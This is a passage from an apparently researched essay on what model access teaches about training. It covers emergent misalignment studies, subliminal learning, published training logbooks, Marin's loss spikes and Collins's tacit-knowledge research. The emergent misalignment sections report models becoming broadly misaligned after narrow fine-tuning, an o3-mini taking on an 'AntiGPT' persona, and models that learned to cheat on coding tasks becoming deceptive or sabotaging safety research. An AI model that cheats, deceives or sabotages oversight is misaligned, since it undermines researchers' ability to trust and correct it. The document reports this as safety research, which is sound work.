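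Evans told Filan that the effect was probably not hard to find. He thought the original GPT-4 might have shown it, in which case OpenAI could have published the result before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI had better access, but outsiders discovered the effect when they happened to run an unusual experiment and then asked the model about unrelated topics.

### What open weights added

An API customer receives the model after fine-tuning, while researchers with the weights can test it throughout. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on either secure or insecure code and tested the resulting models every ten steps. The two groups began to differ in misalignment after about 40 steps. By then they already differed in the security of their code, but they were still learning the task. Stopping early would therefore not have produced a model that wrote insecure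 code but was otherwise harmless.

They also trained the base version of the same model. It answered everything with code, so they placed each question inside a programming task. The base model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers at a high rate, and the one trained on secure code did not. The effect therefore does not require post-training as an assistant. The exact rate is less reliable, because a line of code that displays "join my cult" could count as either insecure code or misalignment.

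With the ordinary questions, the Qwen assistant gave misaligned answers only a few per cent of the time. OpenAI's weaker models were similar, with almost no effect in GPT-4o-mini and very little in GPT-3.5, but GPT-4.1, which is newer than GPT-4o, gave misaligned answers about 50 per cent of the time. A researcher who could afford to experiment only on small models would probably have concluded that training on insecure code was harmless. Evans suggested to 80,000 Hours that weaker models may not register why it is bad to give a beginner code with a hidden flaw.

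The effect had been weak partly because of the dataset. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and others at Imperial College London replaced the insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. According to Betley and colleagues' summary, up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared in models from three families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that these datasets had a stronger effect than insecure code. Within the Qwen and Llama families, larger models still gave more misaligned answers.

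Turner and colleagues also found that a very small change to the weights was enough. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and learns a correction to them. For a weight matrix W the result is

W′ = W + BA

where B has only r columns and A only r rows, and r is called the rank. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers, but a correction of rank 1 needs only 10,000. A single correction of rank 1 made a model broadly misaligned. Someone who has only the API cannot make such a test, because it requires choosing which weights to change.

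Rank may also affect how much misalignment appears. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025) tried ranks from 2 to 512 and found that misalignment peaked at around 50. The suggested reason is that a tightly limited correction can more easily change the assistant's whole character than teach it one narrow skill. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy* similarly found that models could learn to give bad advice in only one subject, but that becoming bad in general was a more stable and efficient solution. With more testing, this claim about what training favours could become a basis for prediction.

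### What OpenAI could do with its own models

OpenAI's researchers repeated and extended the experiment within months. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight subjects, including law, car maintenance and mathematics. All eight produced more misalignment than insecure code did, and subtly wrong answers produced slightly more than absurd ones. Outsiders could have run this part of the study through the API, but other parts required the company's own materials.

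OpenAI trains "helpful-only" versions of its models to answer every request, including harmful ones. The helpful-only GPT-4o became about as misaligned as the public version after the same fine-tuning, so safety training neither caused the effect nor prevented it. Evans's group had reached a similar conclusion using a base model.

Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on the reasoning model o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. Each answer received only a score, which gave the model much less information than written examples of bad advice would have, but it still became misaligned. In some of its written reasoning, which OpenAI's researchers could read in full, the model described itself as having a "bad boy" persona or as "AntiGPT".

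To look for a cause inside GPT-4o, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many separate features. They trained it on activations that GPT-4o produced for part of its own pretraining data, and then proceeded as follows:

1. They measured the average activation of 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning, using prompts that tend to bring out misalignment.
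2. They selected the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most.
3. They added each feature's direction to the activations of the original model, h ← h + αd, where h is the activations, d the direction and α the strength. They kept the ten features that most strongly produced misaligned answers.
4. They subtracted the same directions in the misaligned models, which made their answers less misaligned.

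The strongest of these features, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" feature, responded to text by or about morally bad characters. Its activation separated the misaligned models they examined from the others. It sometimes rose before the ordinary test questions showed a problem, so the company could use it as an early warning during training.

In OpenAI's work, models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Evans described to 80,000 Hours an Anthropic study in which a Claude model did become broadly misaligned after learning to cheat in realistic coding exercises. When researchers used that model to help with their code, it tried to sabotage their safety research. Evans also said that Anthropic's helpful-only models had turned out to be somewhat misaligned, which the company had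 not intended or noticed while using them. Evidently, a company can train a model itself and still not foresee the side effects.

### How much each kind of access could establish

Researchers needed only the API to discover the effect and, with the control datasets, to rule out several explanations. Outsiders also had no other way to learn that GPT-4.1 was more susceptible than GPT-4o. But API users could not examine the fine-tuning while it ran, start from the base model, or look for the toxic persona.

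Researchers with open weights could do all of this on other models, and they have since found internal changes much like those OpenAI reported. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), bad training data strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play in every model tested, and weakened those for refusal and empathy. Most of the features that changed, however, had no obvious connection with morality. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) located the relevant directions before anyone had fine-tuned the model to misbehave, and compared interventions on them with interventions on random directions. So narrow training seems to strengthen a misaligned character that the model already acquired in pretraining.

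This raises the possibility of predicting the effect, which nobody managed to do in 2024. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on a question before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to that question would be afterwards. OpenAI could presumably make such predictions for its own models, but outsiders can make them only for models whose activations they can read.

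### Disagreements about the percentages

*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* describes a replication by outsiders who doubted that the model had become malicious. They asked it questions that people and chatbots usually answer differently, and a judge found its answers much more human than GPT-4o's. They suggested that fine-tuning had damaged the restraint that keeps an assistant from talking like an ordinary person on the internet. OpenAI's helpful-only model is evidence against a simple version of this idea, since it lacked safety training but did not show general misalignment. However, it had still been trained as an assistant, so it remains hard to tell whether the fine-tuned model was malicious or only unfiltered.

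The measured rate of misalignment also depends on which model judges the answers. The blog post *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge* describes a test on 400 new answers, generated in a condition for which a paper had reported about 21.5% misalignment. A later version of GPT-4o put the rate for the new answers at 9.85%, an open-weight judge from OpenAI at 5.75%, and a small Llama model at 0.50%. Because judges can differ this much, researchers cannot safely compare percentages from different studies. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that two models with similar overall rates can misbehave in different ways, and that a low rate can hide a large change in one behaviour.

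*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the misalignment and traced most of an apparent cure to a difference in answer length between the two datasets. A few good examples had seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but when the lengths matched, the models could repeatedly become misaligned and recover. OpenAI had reported that 200 harmless samples removed the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. The later result does not refute this, since the data differed, but it is a reason to check the answer lengths in OpenAI's data too.

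The basic effect has held up despite these criticisms. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of unrelated prompts. Researchers can now predict with some confidence that such data will make a capable model broadly misaligned, but they can't predict to what extent.

### Traits that pass through meaningless data

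In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described another surprising result of fine-tuning, "subliminal learning". *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains the original set-up, in which researchers tell a "teacher" model, for example, that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers alone. Although the numbers contain no reference to cats, the student sometimes acquires the obsession and answers with phrases like "Purrfect!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's API, and also in a small Qwen model.

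According to Cloud and colleagues, the trait passes from teacher to student only if both come from the same earlier model. Researchers with open weights can test this by choosing pairs of models whose origins they know. An API user who sees a trait pass between two hosted models can infer that they are related, but only the company can confirm it. Users of the GPT-3 API had already been wrong about which base model text-davinci-002 was built on.

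*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to the LoRA method of fine-tuning. It tests this on open-weight models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Those who first saw the effect through the API therefore could not find out whether the service used LoRA.

### Training on someone else's machines

Newer training APIs show their users more of the process. Thinking Machines Lab, the company of Mira Murati, opened one called Tinker as a private beta on 1 October 2025, according to eWeek's *Mira Murati’s AI Lab Releases Its First Product Called Tinker*. It offers open-weight models, which Thinking Machines now lists as ranging from one billion to more than a trillion parameters. The user writes an ordinary Python program that runs on a laptop and calls four main functions:

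1. "forward_backward" sends a batch of data and a loss function to the service. The service runs the model and calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each trainable weight.
2. "optim_step" uses the gradient to update those weights. In the simplest case θ ← θ − η∇L, where θ is the weights, L the loss and η the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.
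3. "sample" returns answers from the model in its current state, so that the user can test or reward them.
4. "save_state" keeps a copy of the training so far.

The user can build quite different methods from these parts. With GRPO, for example, the service generates the answers, and the user's laptop calculates the advantages and sends them back as part of the loss.

With Tinker, Thinking Machines divides the cluster's work among processors and deals with hardware failures. The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* tells students that this work causes most of the engineering difficulty, and that they will never touch a GPU. They still choose the data, the loss and the learning rate, see when a run stops improving, and find out whether their fix works. This gives them practice in predicting what a change in post-training will do, but no experience of pretraining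 or of keeping a large run going when machines fail.

Tinker also trains only with LoRA. Thinking Machines believes that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning for many important purposes. That may be true of the user's intended task, but emergent misalignment is a side effect, and its strength seems to vary with LoRA rank. A student who learned about side effects only from LoRA might form expectations that do not hold for fully fine-tuned models.

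### Fine-tuning access in late 2026

OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service through which Evans's group found emergent misalignment. It stopped accepting new customers on 7 May 2026. In July it also excluded organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs. The choice of models was already narrow. In the company forum discussion *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one user complained that only GPT-4.1 models were available for supervised fine-tuning and only o4-mini for reinforcement learning.

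On 14 January 2027 OpenAI will also shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, together with all their fine-tuned versions. Some customers may be able to keep a model longer by arranging dedicated capacity. Otherwise, the misaligned models from the original experiments will become unavailable, as will the GPT-4o judge that graded them.

Outsiders can continue this research on large open-weight models through Tinker or on their own hardware, but they will have no self-service way to test whether the rise from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 continues in OpenAI's newer models.

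## Published training runs: logbooks, checkpoints and open development

Researchers who fine-tune a model, through an API or on their own machines, start from weights that someone else has pretrained. Some developers have also published records of the pretraining. A few have released their engineers' logbooks, others have released checkpoints together with the data, and the Marin project at Stanford University does nearly all its work in public. Reading these records costs almost nothing compared with training a large model. If they taught researchers most of what the trainers learned, it would matter much less that so few organisations train large models.

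### Two months with OPT-175B

In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a language model the size of GPT-3, along with its engineers' day-to-day logbook. Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* said the notes would help other researchers build on the work and would disclose how much compute and human labour it had taken.

Much of the work went into keeping the machines running. *OPT* (2022), the accompanying paper, reports that the team trained on 992 GPUs. Over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones, and the team swapped out over 100 machines. *OPT-175B*, an outside reader's notes on the logbook, estimates that the job was running between 51.7% and 58.9% of the time.

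At times the loss also diverged, meaning that it climbed and did not come back down. The engineers then returned to an earlier checkpoint, which they chose by looking at the loss scale, and resumed with a lower learning rate. Much of the arithmetic used 16-bit numbers, which cannot represent very small values, so the training program multiplied the loss by this scale before calculating gradients and reduced the scale whenever the gradients became too large. *OPT* reports that when the loss diverged, the scale tended to fall suddenly to zero while the activations in the last layer rose sharply. The engineers therefore restarted from a point where the scale was still at least 1.

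Early in the run they also tightened gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient g that is longer than a limit c:

g ← g · min(1, c / ‖g‖)

The team lowered c from 1.0 to 0.3, which helped. The paper calls the learning-rate schedule "empirical" because the team changed it by judgement during training.

*Lessons from OPT logbook*, a blog post, turns the diary into a table of design decisions. It notes, for example, that the team used the simple activation function ReLU because it could not get a newer one, swish, to work well with 16-bit arithmetic. The diary is less useful for finding out which part of a remedy worked, because Meta's engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate at the same time. Google's PaLM had about twenty loss spikes, and according to *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), its engineers recovered by going back to an earlier checkpoint and skipping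 some data. Perhaps that would have been enough for OPT-175B too, but a team in the middle of an expensive run has little reason to try both remedies.

### A trillion tokens with the wrong seed

Papers about finished models rarely describe such troubles. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is a long guide to training language models, based largely on SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters. It includes the mistakes made along the way, and it criticizes published reports for showing only what worked, which makes every decision seem obvious in hindsight.

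The worst of these problems became visible after a trillion tokens, when the model was performing worse than the team expected. Nothing had crashed, and the model was still learning. *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a commentary on the playbook, says the team noticed only because it was rigorously comparing the model's progress.

The team traced the problem to tensor parallelism, a way of splitting each layer's weights among several GPUs. Each GPU fills its share with random numbers before training starts, and a number called the seed determines which ones. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) explains that every GPU in the group had used the same seed.

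A simplified case shows how this can hurt. Suppose two GPUs each hold half of a layer and start with identical weights. Every neuron on the first GPU then has a duplicate on the second, which computes the same value f(a·x) and passes it on with the same weight b. Together they contribute 2b·f(a·x). Because they have the same inputs and weights, training changes them in the same way, so they stay identical and the layer works as if it were half as wide. In a real model, small differences may eventually make them diverge.

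The team fixed the bug by adding each GPU's number to the seed. This could not repair the weights already trained on a trillion tokens, so the team restarted training from the beginning.

Anyone who reads this story can check the seeds in their own code in a minute. Noticing the fault required a fairly precise idea of how good a model of that size should be after a trillion tokens, which the team had because it had something to compare the run with. Learning about this bug does not teach a reader to recognise the next one, which will probably be somewhere else. For instance, training speed also kept dropping during the SmolLM3 run, even when the data was on local storage, because the data loader was building an index that grew with every step.

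### Checkpoints with the data behind them

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built the Pythia models for people who want to study training without training models themselves. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The group trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed. Within each set, all the models trained on the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens over 143,000 steps.

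EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints for each of the 16 Pythia models: the untrained model, ten from the first 512 steps, and one from every thousandth step. It also released a program that reconstructs exactly which text was used at each step of training. Pythia models of different sizes differ in little besides size and the settings that go with it, whereas in most other families the data or its order changed as well.

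Biderman and colleagues chose consistency over performance and expected their models to perform worse as a result. They used a design that people considered harmful in models below six billion parameters, and trained the smallest models on batches of text four to eight times larger than usual. Neither choice caused the expected problems. They also found no clear benefit from removing duplicates from the training data, which contradicted other papers. These experienced trainers had to run the training to discover that their predictions were wrong, though others can now learn the results from a few paragraphs.

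Outsiders can also restart a Pythia model partway through training and change the data it sees from then on. Biderman and colleagues did this themselves, repeating the last 7% or 21% of training from late checkpoints with most pronouns in the text changed to feminine ones. The retrained models scored lower on a targeted measure of gender bias. This method uses only that fraction of a full run's compute and directly tests a guess about pretraining data, but only about data seen late in training.

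The Allen Institute for AI has released similar material for its OLMo models. For the first version, *OLMo* (2024) lists more than 500 checkpoints, the training data, tools for recovering its order, and every measurement logged during training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes its successor and lists other fully open projects, including Amber, DCLM and MAP Neo. OLMo 3 has versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters. OLMo's checkpoints allowed Mao and colleagues to find the stage of training at which random rewards began to work.

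### Predicting what a larger model will memorise

*Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) uses Pythia to test whether engineers can predict which training passages a large model will memorise before paying for the full run. Models sometimes memorise passages from their training data, which is a serious problem if the passages contain personal information. The obvious method is to check what a smaller model, or an early checkpoint of the large one, has memorised.

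The team gave each model the first 32 tokens of a passage and compared its next 32 with the real ones:

score = (number of tokens that match) / 32

A passage counted as memorised only if all 32 matched. The team then measured precision and recall. Precision is the share of the small model's memorised passages that the 12-billion-parameter model also memorised. Recall is the share of the large model's memorised passages that the small model also memorised. The engineer cares more about recall, because a missed passage may leak.

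Training compute is roughly

C = 6 × parameters × tokens

which gives the shares in the second column.

| Predictor | Share of the 12B model's training compute | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M, fully trained | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| 1.4B, fully trained | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 12B, first of seven checkpoints | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 2.8B, fully trained | 23% | 0.909 | 0.658 |
| 6.9B, fully trained | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
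| 12B, sixth of seven checkpoints | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

Suppose the large model memorises 1,000 passages. The smallest model would correctly predict about 197 of them, with nine false alarms, and miss the other 803. Even the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which uses more than half as much compute as the large one, would miss about 205. The figures for checkpoints cover only passages from the earliest part of the data, so their comparison with the smaller models is approximate. If a small model has memorised a passage, the large one almost certainly will too, but the large one may still memorise passages that the small one has not.

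The team was itself surprised by a large spike at a perfect score. It had assumed that a model has a fixed chance of getting each successive token right, which would make longer matches steadily rarer. An earlier draft had reported much higher recall for the checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code. The team shared its drafts with an online community and thanks three readers for finding errors in its results.

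This kind of study still takes a lot of compute. Running the whole dataset through a model once takes about a third as much compute as training it, so the team tested only seven of the 154 checkpoints, and only the first 64 tokens of each passage. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), which reused the models because training new ones would have cost too much, was limited by the spacing of Pythia's checkpoints. Most are 1,000 steps apart, so the study had to treat all the data between two checkpoints as if the model had seen it at the same moment.

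The pessimistic result may partly reflect the all-or-nothing definition. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) used Pythia's checkpoints to track the loss on passages that the finished model had memorised. The loss separated from that on comparison passages within 256 steps for one kind of memorised passage and within 1,000 for another, both less than 1% of the way through training. These are differences between groups, so an engineer can't yet use them to predict which passage will leak. The model has also read very little by then, so some of the gap may exist because certain passages are easier to predict in general. Still, people who had not trained the models found a new clue in the checkpoints three years after the first study.

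### Marin's open laboratory

With Pythia and OLMo, outsiders received the material after the developers had finished. Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford’s Marin foundation model*, call Marin an "open lab", meaning it shares the whole process along with the model. The project registers experiments in numbered public issues before they run, links each issue to the code and results, and publishes failures there too. According to Backlist, a site that collects technology news, the team also publicly forecast the loss for a run of 10²³ FLOP before it happened, and the actual loss was lower. A forecast published beforehand is worth more than one recalled afterwards, although a loss well below the forecast would also mean the forecast was wrong.

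The Marin team begins a training run before it has settled the recipe, takes many measurements, and changes course during the run. In its account of an 8-billion-parameter model, the team explains that nobody fully knew the best recipe at the start. That run went well, so in 2025 the team used nearly the same recipe for a 32-billion-parameter model, but the loss had many more spikes.

Some people following the charts said the run was doomed, some hedged, and others thought the spikes looked acceptable because the model recovered from each one. Marin does not record which of these people had trained large models themselves, so the episode cannot show whether experience made anyone a better judge. The team leaned towards the optimists, and its working notes say that the model was far ahead of Marin's other test models for the same compute.

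The team then tried one remedy after another:

1. At about step 56,400 it tightened gradient clipping from 1.0 to 0.2, because gradients were normally about 0.2 long and much longer ones often came just before a spike.
2. At about step 72,200 it began to limit unusually large changes to the weights, which had always preceded the spikes. It later switched this off by accident for a few thousand steps.
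3. On a tip from Luca Soldaini, it adopted a method from OLMo that skips such changes altogether.
4. At step 80,000 the spikes became unmanageable. The team rebuilt the optimizer's record of recent changes and restarted, which worked for a few thousand steps.
5. It tried a different optimizer, Muon, but after a while the loss began to climb.
6. It changed the architecture by adding QK-Norm, kept the other weights from step 80,000, and continued. The loss was worse at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the spikes disappeared.

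QK-Norm affects attention, the part of the model that decides how much each token should draw on earlier ones. The model represents what a token is looking for as a vector q and what another token offers as a vector k. It compares them with

s = q · k / √d

where d is the length of the list of numbers in each vector. If both vectors double in size, s quadruples. Very large values make attention fix on a single token, and small changes to the weights can then have violent effects. QK-Norm rescales q and k to a standard size before the comparison, so s can't run away in this manner.

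Marin's team started with gradient clipping, as someone who had studied OPT-175B's logbook probably would have. Clipping had helped Meta, but it only softened the spikes in Marin's run. The team knew from other groups' reports that QK-Norm could prevent the spikes, but left it out because in the team's own experience, both the 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial had been stable without it. Marin attributes that decision partly to "hubris".

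This record supports a causal claim better than OPT's does, because the team restarted training without QK-Norm and the spikes came back. It doesn't prove that QK-Norm was necessary, because different settings might also have worked. The team points out that Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without it.

### Leaked answers and a poor shuffle

After step 160,000, Marin's team lowered the learning rate and added better data, including mathematics. The finished model did well except on GSM8K, where it scored about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison. The cause was a file of GSM8K test problems in the training data. The team had changed its software to leave the file out, but the cluster was still using a stored copy of the old data.

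Leaked answers had apparently raised Qwen's scores, but they lowered Marin's. The leaked copies lacked the special marks that the standard test puts around each calculation. Because Marin had learned the problems without these marks, it gave them a very low probability when they appeared in the test. Wu and colleagues had to infer a leak in Qwen from half-finished questions, whereas Marin's team could look in its own files.

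Late in the same phase, the training loss suddenly shifted to a new level, while the loss on separate test text did not. The team suspected the shuffle. To pick training examples in a scrambled order without storing a long list, the program had used

p(x) = (a·x + b) mod N

where N is the number of examples and x counts upwards from zero. This visits every example once if a and N have no common factor. But take N = 1,000, a = 3 and b = 0. The first 100 examples are then numbers 0, 3, 6 and so on up to 297, all from the first third of the file. If neighbouring examples resemble each other, the model gets long stretches of similar text.

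The team replaced this with a Feistel shuffle, which splits each index into two halves and mixes them over several rounds. It also replaced the contaminated mathematics data and repeated the whole phase of about 1.07 trillion tokens. The GSM8K score rose from 54.7% to 69.1%, and the shift in the training loss did not recur. The team changed the data and the shuffle together, so we cannot credit the improved score to either alone.

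Marin's records contain much less about broken hardware than OPT's. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) says that recovery was nearly automatic when Google reclaimed the spare chips the run began on, and that the team spent most of its time on other Marin projects. Google has an interest in praising its own chips, but developers elsewhere have also made repairs routine. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware failures almost every week while training a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 GPUs. The team kept four spare machines, swapped one in and relaunched from the latest checkpoint. Some of what Meta's engineers did by hand in 2022 is now standard procedure or handled by software, and researchers who never did it themselves are probably not missing much.

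### Lasers that would not lase

The sociologist Harry Collins studied a similar problem in physics. In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure and was neither large nor expensive. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later members of five in North America. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, even with internal reports, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had hired someone from one. Collins adds that this does not prove that nobody could ever build one from written sources alone.

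One reason was that the wire from a large capacitor to the upper electrode had to be short and nobody thought to mention it, as Collins explains in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. People with only a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, so their wire was too long and the laser didn't work.

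The inventors could not have written complete instructions anyway, because they did not fully understand the laser. One physicist had four contradictory theories of how it worked. Some instructions were also needlessly strict. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, got the impression that the shape had to be very precise, and found the electrodes impossible to make. Another laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, a third used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

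The same could easily be true of training recipes. Meta's remedies for divergence may include a step that, like the exact electrode, is unnecessary but that everyone copies because it was in place when the run recovered. Readers cannot tell from the log which precautions are unnecessary. To test one, they would have to train a model without it.

In other respects, people who study open training runs are better off than the laser builders. The code, the data and its order contain more information than a circuit diagram, including details that the developer never thought important, such as Marin's shuffling formula, and others can find these later. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* reports that one researcher reproduced the main stages of post-training on a single machine within weeks, working mainly from SmolLM3's published recipe. This is the company's account of its own work, and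 it concerns post-training, which doesn't require keeping a large cluster running. Still, Collins looked for this kind of success from published material and did not find it.

Secrecy also played a part in the laser story. Some laboratories, afraid of competitors, answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that its articles always proved it had built the laser but never enabled anyone else to build one. Tacit knowledge alone therefore can't explain his result, and Marin's openness removes some of the obstacle, but not all of it. Late in the study, an unusually detailed article appeared, with scale drawings and part numbers, but an American group that decided to follow it still began by telephoning its authors.

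### Passing as a physicist

Collins later became an example of someone who understood a science without practising it. He had studied gravitational-wave physicists for more than 30 years, according to *Faking it for physicists* (2006). That year he answered seven questions set by an expert in the field, and a panel of physicists took his answers for those of an experienced colleague. Collins calls this interactional expertise, which means fluency in the language of a specialism without the ability to do the work.

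Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, acknowledge the test's limits. It contained no mathematics, the answers were edited to remove obvious differences of style, and Collins had by then spent nearly a decade in close contact with the physicists. They claim that conversation can give an outsider enough understanding of a practice to make technical judgements, but not the ability to carry it out.

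Their best illustration is an argument in 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a gravitational-wave detector with four-kilometre arms. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced the noise enough, and that making the detector a hundred times longer would supply the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had run in the configuration the large detector would need. It had not, and Barish agreed that new kinds of noise could therefore appear, though he considered them an engineering matter.

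Collins drew on objections from a scientist inside LIGO to find the weak point in an argument from a small system to a large one. A similar argument led Marin's team to leave out QK-Norm. Collins later tried to work out principles of data analysis for himself, an attempt that he and Evans describe as futile and perhaps misguided.

This suggests that talking to trainers may help people who don't train models more than reading does. Argonne National Laboratory, which has some of the largest American research computers, ran a course in which people experienced in big runs taught others what to do and what to avoid. Its *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) covers failures, checkpoints and automatic restarts. But a day's course gives far less contact with experts than Collins had over a decade of lunches with physicists. Outsiders can get closer to what he did by following Marin's issues and arguing with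 the team about a run before anyone knows its outcome.

Collins and Evans warn that a clear explanation makes readers feel they understand a science when they do not. The retrospective presents Marin's troubles in such a logical sequence that readers can easily believe they would have chosen QK-Norm at step 56,400. They can test this by stopping at that point in the record and writing down which remedy they think will work before reading on. Collins's success does not show how well such readers would do, because his judges tested how well he could talk, not whether he could predict the result of an experiment.

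### What the public record leaves out

Complete logbooks are uncommon. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) says developers have released them only "on rare occasions" and cites Meta's as an example. *Publicly available training LLM/VLM logbooks* (2024), a practitioner's list, calls them one of the best sources for learning about instabilities, but its entries cover only 2021 to 2023. The publicly documented models are also behind the frontier. Marin's largest run in these accounts used about 6.4 trillion tokens, while leading models have used tens of trillions. Marin encountered new kinds of failure between 8 and 32 billion parameters. If others appear at the scale of leading models, the public record does not contain them.

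It also includes little information about training data. Marin's team could adopt Qwen3's architecture because Alibaba had published it, but the team says it does not know the details of Qwen's or Gemma's pretraining mixtures. On MATH, a test of competition math problems, Qwen 2.5 32B scored 36.3% and Marin scored 15.3%, and Marin's team can't look up which of Alibaba's data choices caused the gap.

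Records of failed experiments are the hardest to find. According to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, testing ideas, hunting bugs and repeating experiments often costs more than anything else in a project. A company's engineers remember which ideas failed, but outsiders who know only the final recipe may spend months on one of them. Some knowledge spreads slowly even when nobody is hiding it. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) describes how Russian physicists measured how long sapphire rings after someone strikes it. Nobody in the West managed to repeat the measurements until the summer of 1999, about 20 years later.

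## Training small models oneself, and what carries over to large ones

Researchers can practice making training decisions by training a small model, which can now cost less than $100. They choose the data, the architecture and the learning rate, and find out within hours whether a guess was right. Reading the record of a large training run doesn't give them this practice, because other people made the decisions. However, some of what they learn from a small model will be true only of small models.

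### A course that builds a language model from nothing

Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto teach CS336, a course on building language models from scratch, which most recently ran from March to June 2026. Stanford compares it to classes in which students write an entire operating system. Students receive very little starting code and write at least ten times as much code as in other classes.

Liang's opening lecture explains why researchers should still train small models themselves. AI researchers once trained their own models, then downloaded models such as BERT and fine-tuned them, and now often just prompt a company's model. Each step made them more productive by hiding details. But *CS336 Lecture 1*, a set of notes on the lecture, calls these abstractions "leaky", meaning the hidden details still affect what the user sees. A programmer can go for years without knowing how a compiler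 works, but someone who trained Qwen2.5 without knowing what its chat template did could easily mistake the template's effect for an effect of the training.

The course has five assignments:

1. Students write a tokenizer, a model and an optimizer (the program that adjusts the weights), and train a minimal language model with them.
2. They measure where the computing time goes, write their own version of FlashAttention-2, a faster way to compute attention, and spread the training over several GPUs.
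3. They fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss of a large run from the results of smaller ones.
4. They turn raw web pages into training data by filtering them and removing duplicates, and try to improve the model this way.
5. They use supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train models to reason about mathematical problems.

Even this course leaves some of the training to others. For the third assignment, students get results from a training API. They have a limited budget of small runs and must project the results of a larger one, which is close to writing down a prediction before an experiment.

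Liang distinguishes mechanics, mindset and intuitions, three kinds of knowledge listed in *LLMR*, the notes of another course. Mechanics are how things work, for example how a model runs across many GPUs. Mindset is the habit of getting the most out of the hardware and taking scale seriously. Intuitions are a sense of which data and modelling decisions will give good accuracy. Liang thinks a course with small models can teach mechanics and mindset, because both also apply to large models. It can teach intuitions only in part, because a decision that works at one scale may not work at another.

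Some successful decisions also have no explanation that could be taught. Noam Shazeer introduced SwiGLU, now a common component, in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) and attributed its success to "divine benevolence". A student can learn that SwiGLU works but has no theory for predicting when it will stop working.

This division is based on the teachers' experience, not measurement. Asking students before and after the course to predict the results of training runs would be an easy way to test part of it. Liang's "intuitions" are narrower than research intuition, since someone who knows the mechanics can predict a good deal by calculation.

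### What a narrow model suggests about a wide one

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. In each layer, attention lets a token draw on other tokens in the context, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes the token by itself. The layer represents each token by d numbers, and d is the layer's width. If a multiplication and an addition each count as one operation, the cost per token is as follows:

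- Attention multiplies the token's numbers by four matrices of size d × d, which takes 4 × 2d² = 8d² operations.
- The MLP expands the d numbers to 4d and shrinks them back, using two matrices with 4d² entries each. This takes 2 × 2 × 4d² = 16d² operations.
- Attention also compares the token with the n tokens in the context and then combines what they offer. Each step takes 2nd operations, so together they take 4nd.

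The total is 24d² + 4nd. Only 4nd depends on the length of the context, and its share of the total is

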